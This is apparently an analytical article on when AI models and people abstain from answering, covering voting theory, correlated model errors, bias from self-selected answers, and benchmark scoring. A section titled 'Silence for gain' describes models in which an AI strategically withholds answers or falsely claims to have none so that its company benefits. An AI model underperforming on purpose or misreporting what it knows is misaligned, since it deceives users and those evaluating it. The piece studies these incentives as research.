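The stronger evidence comes from rounds in which a computer always cast two or four votes for the first jar. The theory predicts that some uninformed students will then vote for the second jar, to cancel the computer's votes and let the informed students decide. When the jars were equally likely to be correct, the predicted rates were 36% against two computer votes and 76% against four, and the observed rates were 43% and 77%. Even when the first jar had a 5/9 chance of being correct, uninformed students voted for the second 30% and 58% of the time.

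The uninformed students did less well when the first jar was slightly more likely and the computer cast no votes. They should all have abstained, but a small reason to favour the first jar was enough to make some of them vote for it. These votes made up about 20% of the uninformed students' choices.

Any student who drew a white ball knew for certain that they had learned nothing, an advantage that AI models usually lack. A language model that has misremembered a fact may have no sign of its error, so it can fail to abstain even if it reasons correctly about when its vote would matter.

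### Silence for gain

A company can also make money by having its AI abstain. *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a company whose AI competes with a human question-and-answer forum and also learns from it. When a new topic appears, such as a new programming language, the AI has no data on it. Only people who use the forum create data that improves the AI. The company may therefore gain by having the AI answer less helpfully at first, or claim to have no answer, so that more people go to the forum.

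The worked example has ten rounds, and the forum is always worth 0.5 to a user on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI's quality starts at 0 and rises as data accumulates. By the fifth round, its quality reaches 0.59 if it has answered everyone who asked, but 0.70 if it stayed silent for the first four rounds. Over all ten rounds, the early silence raises the company's revenue by about 5% and the total benefit to users by about 8%.

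Users gain partly because a poor AI can do more harm as it improves. While it is still much worse than the forum, a small improvement attracts more people, who get worse answers than the forum would have given them. Improvement helps users overall once the AI's quality is less than 1.28/*β* below the value of the forum, where *β* measures how strongly users respond to differences in quality. In the example, this threshold is about 0.37.

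Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that users as a whole are no worse off if the AI starts withholding answers while its quality is below the threshold and resumes only once its quality is above it. If it resumes too soon, the extra data can make it just good enough to draw people away from a better forum. In some versions of the model, withholding answers raises the company's revenue and makes users worse off.

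The model has only one AI company. With several, users might take their questions to a competitor instead of the forum, so no company would want to abstain alone. Its forum is also passive, whereas *From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) lets the forum refuse questions that the AI company proposes. In simulations with real Stack Exchange questions, the questions most surprising to models were often not those that attracted the most views. Without revealing its private information, the AI company still got 51% to 63% of the benefit possible with full openness, and the forum got 58% to 70%.

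These mathematical models and simulations don't describe what any company does, but they show why an AI system may abstain from a question it could answer well. If a system sometimes abstains to gain an advantage, other systems can no longer use its abstentions as a sign that a question is hard, and it may have a large edge on some of the questions it skips.

### Shared goals and known quality

The argument for abstaining from a vote assumes that all voters share the goal of a correct group answer. That assumption is reasonable when one operator runs all the models and cares only about the final answer. It fails if each model is scored on its own answers, or if the models belong to rival companies. A weak model that gets a point for every correct answer raises its score by voting, even when its vote makes the group less accurate.

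Voters must also know roughly how good the others are. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's voters know how likely others are to be informed, and McMurray's know how accuracy is distributed. Language models often have a poor sense of their relative ability. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) combines models' forecasts with those of markets and crowds. Past relative performance predicted moderately well when a model would beat the outside forecast, ranking a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 68% of the time. The models' stated confidence did so 46% to 50% of the time, no better than chance.

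Telling models who the expert is may not be enough to make them defer. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) finds that teams of language models fell short by 6.3% to 41.1% even with that information. They tended to compromise between views, and larger teams did worse. Compromising also made it harder for a malicious member to mislead them, so training models to defer more readily could make them easier to mislead.

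### Do models make the same mistakes?

The voting examples also assumed independent errors. If the two 60% voters always made the same mistakes, they would outvote the expert every time they were wrong, and the majority would be right only 60% of the time. Three 80% voters with identical errors would be right 80% of the time, no better than one. Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for having weaker models abstain, and they make adding models of equal quality less useful.

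AI models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may arise because some wrong options are more plausible than others, but shared errors make a majority vote less reliable whatever their cause.

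A standard way to express the loss is to convert the number of voters, *n*, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By this measure, the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

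Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had erred independently. The best single model scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine models agreed on the first dataset, they were wrong about 9% of the time. The answers counted as correct were majority votes among 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which those people disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

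Adding more models cannot solve the problem if they share errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a minimum error rate for a majority vote, however many models take part. It assumes that each model's error depends on a hidden score, part of which is common to all the models. If each model is right 80% of the time and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, a majority vote would be right only about 88% of the time, even with unlimited models. A majority vote of three independent, equally accurate models would do slightly better.

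Weaker models can make a panel's errors more independent, but they are also less accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT, Claude and Grok scored 93.3% together, without the others, so the best arrangement was for the other eight models to abstain. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the small models were nearly as accurate as the leading ones, and the mixed panel did best, scoring 71.3% compared with 68.0% for GPT, Claude and Grok. This fits McMurray's finding that more voters should take part when their abilities are similar.

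Self-selection removes shared errors only if the models have low confidence in them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared on difficult science questions. The comparison covers only 46 questions, so it is weak evidence of how common confident shared errors are. Such errors would pass a confidence threshold, and agreement between the models would make them look more reliable.

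Forecasts appear even more closely linked. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus forecasting questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. These are older models, and the measure overstates how much their mistakes overlap. It compares each forecast with an outcome of 0 or 1, so two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if nobody could have made better forecasts.

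A model can have an edge even when models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, but a system that could tell which model to trust on each question would have had a lot of room to improve on the best one.

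## How biased is a pool of volunteered answers?

Suppose model A answers 40 of 100 test questions and gets 36 right, while model B answers all 100 and gets 80 right. A's selective accuracy is 90% and B's is 80%, so a ranking by selective accuracy puts A first. But B got 38 right on the 40 questions that A answered.

| | The 40 questions A answered | The 60 questions A declined | All 100 questions |
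|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | Unknown | Between 36% and 96% |
| Model B | 95% | 70% | 80% |

B's overall accuracy is lower only because it also answered 60 questions that were harder for it. It did better than A on the questions both answered and gave more than twice as many right answers in total.

Penalizing errors can put A ahead, but only by rewarding its choice of questions. If each error costs *k* points, A scores 36 − 4*k* and B scores 80 − 20*k*, so A wins when *k* is above 2.75. Letting A choose the questions and B answer them would score 38 − 2*k*, which beats A at any penalty. However, B's lead on the shared questions is only two answers, which could easily be luck, so a reliable comparison would need a much longer test.

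### Why the answers are missing

Missing answers do little harm if they are a random sample. If A had skipped 60 questions because its internet connection kept failing, 90% would be a fair estimate of its accuracy on all 100. Statisticians call such answers *missing completely at random*.

Suppose instead that A skips more mathematics questions than history questions, but skips at random within each subject. The skipped answers are *missing at random*, a confusing term for a pattern the evaluator can explain with information they have. Correcting for subject removes the bias. If A skips the questions it expects to get wrong, and the evaluator can't tell which those are, the skipped answers are *missing not at random*. No calculation based only on the answered questions can recover A's accuracy on the full set of questions without further assumptions. When a model abstains because it lacks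 knowledge, its answers are usually missing not at random.

The size of the bias follows from simple arithmetic:

selective accuracy − full accuracy = (1 − coverage) × (accuracy on answered questions − accuracy on declined questions).

If A would get 60% of its declined questions right, the bias is 0.6 × 30, or 18 percentage points, and its accuracy on all questions is 72%.

The bias can be much smaller in practice. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, it was only about 5 points for GPT-4o, because the model's choices to answer or abstain only weakly predicted whether it would be right. The better a model is at abstaining on questions it would get wrong, the more its selective accuracy overstates its full accuracy.

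### Bounds and shared questions

Without any assumptions, an evaluator knows only that A would get between none and all of its 60 declined questions right, so its full accuracy is between 36% and 96%. The width of this range always equals the share of questions declined. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives a range of 30.0% to 86.6%. This includes the 63.7% it scored when it had to answer everything, but the range would be of little use without that measurement.

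Two modest assumptions narrow the range: that A would do at least as well on the declined questions as random guessing, and that it would do no better on them than on those it answered. If the questions have four options, A's full accuracy would then be between 51% and 90%. Either assumption could fail, since trick questions can push accuracy below chance and a badly calibrated model may decline questions it would have got right. B's 80% is still inside the range. To match it, A would need to get 44 (73%) of the declined questions right, while B got 70% of them right.

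Scoring both models on the questions they both answered requires no assumptions about the missing answers, but the result applies only to those questions. It also tends to favor the model that chose them. B's lead on the 40 questions A chose is therefore stronger evidence for B than a lead on 40 random questions would be, while a lead for A would have been weaker evidence.

The number of questions that every model answered also falls quickly as more models are compared. If five models each independently answered 40% of questions, all five would answer only about 1% of them. Real models would overlap more because they find similar questions easy, but a comparison on those shared questions would leave out most of the hard ones. Forecasting tournaments sometimes adjust for each question's difficulty instead, to compare people who answered different questions.

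### Weighting by the chance of answering

If A answers one in five geometry questions, an evaluator can count each of those answers five times. Pollsters do something similar when too few young people respond to a survey. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) applies this idea to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories.

In their example, a classifier answers 50 easy inputs and gets them all right. It also answers a random 10 of 50 harder inputs and gets 8 right. Its selective accuracy is 58 out of 60, or 97%. Counting each harder answer five times gives 50 + 40 right answers, so its estimated full accuracy is 90%. A rival that gets only 6 of the 10 harder inputs right has an estimated full accuracy of 80%, which is ten points lower, but its selective accuracy is 93%, only about three points lower.

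Weighting works only if, among inputs that the evaluator treats as alike, the decision to answer doesn't depend on whether the answer would be right. Choe and colleagues prove that this is true whenever the test data are independent of the training data, because the classifier has no access to the correct labels. But in their proof, inputs count as alike only if they are identical. An evaluator who knows only that a question is about geometry will still overestimate a system that picks the geometry questions it can solve. The proof also assumes that the classifier always makes the same prediction for the same input. A language model may draft a different answer each time and withhold the drafts that look doubtful, in which case even its answers to one repeated question are a biased sample.

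Every input must also have some chance of getting an answer. A fixed confidence threshold violates this condition because the system never answers inputs that fall below it, leaving no answers from those inputs to weight. Choe and colleagues suggest that auditors require companies to supply classifiers with at least a small, agreed probability of answering any given input.

Weighted estimates can be imprecise because a few rare answers get large weights. In a simulation with 2,000 inputs, weighting alone gave confidence intervals twice as wide as those from a method that also predicts the missing scores from the observed ones. Prediction without weighting was worse, as its 95% intervals missed the true value 91% of the time instead of the expected 5%.

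Choe and colleagues also compared two image classifiers that made identical predictions, but one abstained when its confidence was below 80% and the other when it was below 50%. The stricter classifier's average score on the images it answered was 0.06 higher, on a scale where a perfect score is 1. The two were equally able, and the gap came only from which images each one answered. The combined method correctly found no difference, although fixed thresholds break one of its conditions. It helped that the two classifiers abstained on similar images.

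### Heckman's selection model

Weighting fails when a model uses information the evaluator lacks to decide whether to answer. The economist James Heckman proposed a correction for this in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979) and applied it to women's employment. Researchers know wages only for women who have jobs, and women who would earn little may choose not to work.

The correction uses two equations. For a model that writes essays on some topics and declines others, they would be:

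the model answers if *a* + *u* > 0

score = *b* + *z*.

The evaluator can predict *a* and *b* from the topic but can't observe *u* or *z*, which follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of *ρ*. If the model is keener to write when it will do unexpectedly well, *ρ* is positive. The average score of the essays it submits is then too high by

*ρ* × *σ* × *φ*(*a*)/*Φ*(*a*),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of *z*, *Φ*(*a*) is the chance of answering, and *φ*(*a*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *a*. At 40% coverage, the ratio is about 0.97. With a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 10 marks, the submitted essays overstate the model's average by almost 5 marks.

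An analyst doesn't need to know *ρ* in advance. They first use all the topics, including the declined ones, to estimate the chance that the model answers each. They then calculate the ratio for each submitted essay and include it as an extra variable when predicting scores. The coefficient on this variable estimates *ρ* × *σ*.

The method relies heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023) note in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* that, without further constraints, only this assumption identifies the answer, and it does so weakly. Identification is even harder when outcomes are simply right or wrong, and an unconstrained model may recover the wrong values.

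Economists therefore look for something that affects whether people take part but not how well they do. With a language model, an evaluator could randomly vary the stated penalty for errors. Suppose that a lower penalty leads A to answer 50 questions instead of 40, and its right answers rise from 36 to 43. A gets 7 of the 10 additional questions right, so its accuracy falls as it answers more. This method works only if the penalty doesn't also change the answers themselves, and the evaluator still has to guess how A would do on the remaining 50 questions.

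Balachandar and colleagues use a different constraint. They estimate patients' risk of disease when only some have been tested, and they fix the average risk using published prevalence figures. The equivalent for model A would be its accuracy over all 100 questions, which is the number the evaluator wants to find.

### Forcing some answers

The evaluator can measure that number directly by requiring answers to a random sample of the declined questions. Suppose A has to answer 30 of its 60 declined questions and gets 18 right. That suggests an accuracy of 60% on all the declined questions and 72% on the full test, where the margin of error is about 7.5 points. B's 80% is just outside this range.

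Random forcing doesn't require knowing why A abstained, but it does assume that A's forced answer is the one it would have given if declining had never been an option. A model might still refuse, or it might answer carelessly because it has already judged the question too hard. The questions must also be drawn at random from those A declined, not chosen because someone finds them interesting.

This is much cheaper for AI systems than for people or banks. A company can have its chatbot answer a question it had declined, record the answer without showing it to the customer, and have an expert mark it later. Because this method costs little and requires few assumptions, it is usually the best of these repairs for anyone who controls the model.

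### When outcomes depend on the choice

Recovering the answers a system withheld doesn't help if nobody can check whether they are correct. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. The defendants with recorded outcomes are therefore not a random sample. The judge may also have noticed things in court that no database contains.

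Past data can show how a stricter policy would have worked but not a more lenient one. Lakkaraju and colleagues' *contraction* method therefore starts from the decisions of a lenient judge. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants. A strict judge releases 70 of another 100, and 12 of those 70 fail to return. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 releases by risk and removes the 20 riskiest. If 8 of the remaining 70 failed to return, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The comparison is fair only if the court assigned defendants to judges at random, and the method can't test any policy that releases more than 90%.

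The same approach could work for AI systems whose answers have consequences. If a cautious repair assistant and a bold one get similar requests, the bold one's records can show what would happen at the cautious one's coverage. The cautious one's records can't show how the repairs it didn't try would have turned out.

Worst-case bounds also apply to volunteered answers. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing an AI system with the people whose decisions produced the data. The uncertainty comes only from cases that the AI would accept but the people rejected. If loan officers approved 55 of the 70 applicants an AI would approve, and 5 of those 55 defaulted, the AI's approvals would have led to between 5 and 20 defaults.

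A randomized trial can remove this uncertainty for a different comparison, between people who see the AI's advice and people who don't. The two groups get about the same share of applicants who would default. If one group approves fewer of them, it must have rejected more, so the records of approved loans are enough to calculate the difference in errors. D'Amour points out that the remaining errors harm different people. The lender loses money on bad loans, while a wrong refusal harms an applicant who would have repaid, and that harm never appears in the records.

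Observing outcomes for only a selected set of cases affects training as well as testing. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) discusses models trained on cases that people chose to act on. These models learn the risk among those cases, which can differ from the risk among people with the same recorded characteristics. A confidence checker trained only on answers that a chatbot chose to show would have the same flaw, and might overestimate the accuracy of the answers the chatbot withheld.

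### Crowds that choose their questions

Selection can improve a pool of answers while biasing measurements of it. *Strategic Sample Selection* (2018) proves that if an evaluator expects the selection and allows for it, selection can make their conclusions more or less accurate, depending on how the data are distributed. With normally distributed noise, selection makes them more accurate.

Bennett's experiments with crowds, first published with Benjamin, Mistry and Steyvers in 2018, are a practical test. In the first experiment, 39 paid online workers chose their questions and 44 were assigned questions at random. Each worker answered the same number of questions, so the group that chose gave fewer answers in total, but it still did better.

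If the choosing crowd had answered the seven questions that every chooser skipped, its accuracy would be 79% with all seven wrong and 86% with all seven right, above the assigned crowd's 73.0% in both cases. In the repeat of this design, the choosers again left seven questions unanswered, and their accuracy would be between 72.5% and 79.5%. The assigned crowd's 78.5% falls within that range, so the repeat doesn't settle which crowd was more accurate.

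Picking easier questions doesn't fully explain why the choosers did better. *A Bayesian model of knowledge and metacognitive control* (Bennett, Benjamin and Steyvers, 2017) compared the two groups question by question, using data from the first experiment, and still found strong evidence that the choosers were right more often. The paper also modelled whether each person feels that they know an answer, a feeling that affects both what they choose and how often they are right. In this model, the two groups had almost the same estimated average ability, as expected from random assignment. An analyst who ignored the choices would have concluded that the choosers knew more.

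The choices were also evidence of what each person knew, so the statistical model could identify who knew what with much more certainty in the group whose members chose which questions to answer. In an AI system, a record of which questions each model declines could similarly help to estimate its strengths, provided that the model abstains because it lacks knowledge.

Another 83 people took a harder test. The crowd assigned its questions was right 46.0% of the time, slightly worse than chance, while the crowd that chose its questions was right 58.5% of the time. Individuals who chose their questions averaged 53.9%, compared with 48.6% for those who were assigned them, a difference too small to be conclusive.

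The strength of the evidence depends on the measure. Bennett reports Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference. A value of 1 favors neither. On the easier test, the Bayes factor was only 1.9 for majority answers, but 4,847 for the average share of people who got each question right, which was 79.1% with choice and 67.4% without. The two measures differed in a similar way in the version with no limit on answers. Choice clearly improved average accuracy in most of these tests, but there is much less evidence that it turned wrong majorities into right ones.

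Questions that nobody volunteers to answer are easy to cover. Bennett and colleagues simulated a hybrid crowd that used volunteers' answers where there were any and one assigned person's answer where there were none. This crowd did well across all the questions. A designer of an AI system could likewise assign a model to every question that no model volunteers for.

Language models may gain less than people do from choosing which questions to answer. Blandfort and Pawar found that the same subjects tend to be hard for different models, so models that choose freely might pick the same easy questions. Because their errors are correlated, each extra answer to those questions would be less useful.

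Choosing who takes part may matter as much as letting participants choose their questions. In later experiments, Bennett included six questions with no correct answer and looked at who declined them. When people could choose what to answer, declining these six questions predicted how much they contributed to the crowd better than their accuracy did. This test may not work for language models, since recognizing that a question has no valid answer seems to be a separate skill for them.

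### Unequal effects on groups

Abstention can raise a system's average accuracy while making it less accurate for some of the people it serves. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. They chose tasks where classifiers tend to rely on a misleading clue. For example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest drain, so a classifier may learn to look for the drain instead. It then misses patients who have fluid but no drain, who are still waiting for treatment.

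Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained much less. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, halving coverage raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-lowest group rose from 77% to 95%. On a task about hair colour in celebrity photographs, the lowest-accuracy group's accuracy fell. On the other three datasets, including the X-rays, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. In a post on the Stanford AI Lab blog, the researchers add that these rises never exceeded 10 points, except at very low coverage, where few answers remain and the estimates are unreliable.

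The classifier's *margin* explains this. The margin equals the classifier's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of its confidence when its answer is wrong. For two options, Jones and colleagues use a confidence scale on which 0 means 50% sure and 1 means about 88% sure. A system that abstains whenever its confidence is below 1 removes the cases with margins between −1 and 1. Its selective accuracy, which is its accuracy on the cases it answers, depends on how many right answers remain with margins of 1 or higher and how many wrong answers remain with margins of −1 or lower.

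Suppose the margins in each of three groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the groups make up 80%, 15% and 5% of cases.

| Group | Average margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy when abstaining below 88% confidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (80% of cases) | 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Medium (15%) | 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| Small (5%) | −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |
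| All cases | | 78% | 90% | 49% |

Average accuracy improves by 12 points, but the gap between the large and medium groups widens, and the small group's accuracy falls by almost half. Most of the small group's margins are negative, so the classifier is more often confidently wrong about it than confidently right. Abstaining removes the low-confidence cases, which include many of the group's right answers, and leaves the confident errors.

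Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this for symmetric distributions of margins that meet a condition on their shape, as the normal distribution does. Raising the threshold never lowers a group's accuracy if it is at least 50% with no abstention, and never raises it if it starts below 50%. Even a group whose accuracy rises can fall further behind other groups. If two groups' margins have the same bell-like shape but one group's are lower, that group's accuracy is never higher than it would be if the system kept the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but picked them without regard to group.

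If the classifier were well calibrated within each group, at least 88% of the answers above an 88% threshold would be right in every group, and any inequality would appear in coverage rather than accuracy. Calibration over all cases isn't enough, because errors in a small group barely affect the total.

Jones and colleagues had some success with a training method that minimizes the error of whichever group is doing worst. It made accuracy more equal across groups before any abstention, and accuracy on the worst group then improved on all five datasets as coverage fell, though small gaps remained on two. The method requires a group label for each training example. A hospital could label its X-rays for chest drains once it knew they were a misleading clue, but it would have little reason to look for the problem while average accuracy was rising.

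## Which questions do language models decline in benchmarks?

The main evidence about which questions language models decline comes from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give a model no reason to decline, because they score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models therefore guess when they are unsure, like students in a hard exam, and that this helps explain why they state falsehoods with confidence (hallucinate).

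### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that abstaining is never the best choice when it scores the same as an error, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, bluffing may score higher than admitting uncertainty, because a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair response with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

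The theory from Kalai and colleagues also predicts which questions a model will tend to guess on. A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text. No pattern in that text reveals a stranger's birthday, so the model can only learn birthdays that the text states. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of such facts a model gets wrong at this stage is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, so models rarely get them wrong. Later training could teach a model to decline questions about rare facts, but developers who choose models by accuracy have little reason to train them to do so.

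An experiment in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* supports the claim that rewards shape guessing. It compared two versions of Qwen3-14B. The first was trained with a reward that gave a point for a right answer and nothing for an error or an abstention, and the second with a reward that penalized errors. On a later test that penalized errors, the first version scored -0.133 and the second 0.034, where always abstaining would score 0.

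The same effect is harder to show for public leaderboards, because they can influence a model only through its developers' decisions. Developers don't always choose the model that guesses more. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declines most questions on one factual test and answers fewer correctly than the older o4-mini.

Users also sometimes want a model to guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argues that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail can be useful in programming. A programmer can often run the code to see whether it works, so a failed attempt does little harm.

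Another objection is that better models will know the answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that accuracy can never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. But if models come to know nearly everything else, guessing will affect fewer scores.

No single penalty for errors suits every user, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in each question, which they call an *open rubric*. They acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it must be before answering, so a model that does well on such a test may not behave the same way in ordinary use. Sorting answers into right, wrong and declined also ignores hedged answers such as "I would guess 1953".

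### Three grades on SimpleQA

SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years a particular Mexican politician was vice president. A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it right, wrong or not attempted. Many developers report only the share marked right, which doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on the test twice, once with the questions alone and once with an instruction never to abstain.

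| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22% |

When given only the questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. In the second run, when GPT-5-mini had to answer, its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. If the instruction didn't change its other answers, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined. Abstaining had reduced its right answers by about a quarter and its errors by nearly three quarters.

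GPT-5-mini therefore declined mostly the right questions, but it still answered too many for a test that deducts one point for each wrong answer. It got more questions wrong than right, so it would have scored higher by declining everything.

Models can also abstain when their answers to the same question conflict. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice, then judge whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise. The error rates below are approximate because they are derived from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

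| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Share of added abstentions that replaced an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 77% |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But with a one-point penalty, it raises every model's score. Up to a third of the added abstentions replaced a right answer, and the check can't catch mistakes that a model makes consistently.

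### Rankings on AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis runs the test and scores each model by subtracting its percentage of wrong answers from its percentage of right ones. Scores range from -100 to 100, and a model that declines every question gets 0.

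Scores have risen quickly. In November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By autumn 2026 the best score was 54, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, whose results predate the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, shows how much a ranking can depend on how it treats abstentions.

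| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Selective accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | At most 66% | At most 18% | At least 16% | At least 79% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% | 54 |

Some of these figures are calculated from others. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it got 22% wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the known figures are its net score of 54 and its *hallucination rate* of 11%, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right. If *a* is its accuracy, then *a* − 0.11(1 − *a*) = 0.54, so *a* is about 0.59. The limits for Opus 5.5 assume its accuracy was no higher than the 66% it reached at a slightly lower effort setting.

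Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of the three models but the lowest net score, while Gemini 4 Carbon is the reverse. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 got about nine more right than Gemini 4 Carbon and 17 more wrong, so it would have the higher score if the penalty for an error were less than about half a point. The figures don't show how many of the questions Gemini 4 Carbon declined it would have answered correctly, because measuring that would require making it answer them.

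An update to a model can look better or worse depending on the measure. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on the earlier set of questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The shares of right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 percentage points, so the net score didn't change. Selective accuracy fell by about a point.

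The hallucination rate can be misleading because it can rise when a model learns more. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it declined, the rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%, even though the number of wrong answers hasn't changed.

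This may explain part of the rise in hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The rate rose by 14 points to 50%, while accuracy rose by 7 points. If Opus 4.8 had answered half the questions correctly, the extra knowledge alone would have raised its hallucination rate from 36% to about 42%. The rest of the increase would have to come from more wrong answers, which fits Artificial Analysis' explanation that Opus 5 answers more often when uncertain.

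The measure now affects a widely used overall ranking. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* reports that accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of Artificial Analysis' main index and the non-hallucination rate for 5%. If both count as plain percentages, a model with Fable 5.1's results would gain 0.10 index points by correctly answering one more question in a hundred, but lose about 0.11 because its hallucination rate would rise. The index rewards avoiding errors, but it can also reward withholding correct answers.

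Some scores also combine the answers of two models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5 passed 9% of AA-Omniscience questions to Opus 4.8. These deferrals are often for safety reasons, so they may reveal little about what Fable 5 knows. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The first is more useful to someone choosing a service, but neither measures Fable 5's knowledge alone.

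### Questions that nobody can answer

Every question on SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience is supposed to have an answer, so a model gives up some chance of being right whenever it declines. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognize questions that have no definite answer. For example, a dog's owner might ask how much medicine to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight.

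AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or depend on personal opinion. Others lack necessary facts, are ambiguous, or concern events after the model's training. For some mathematics and science problems, AbstentionBench deletes the background information and keeps only the final question.

No model can answer an AbstentionBench question that depends on a dog's unstated weight, so a model loses no correct answers by declining it. The benchmark's questions about recent events are an exception, because a model with newer training data might be able to answer them. When a model declines an obscure question on SimpleQA, however, another model may know the answer.

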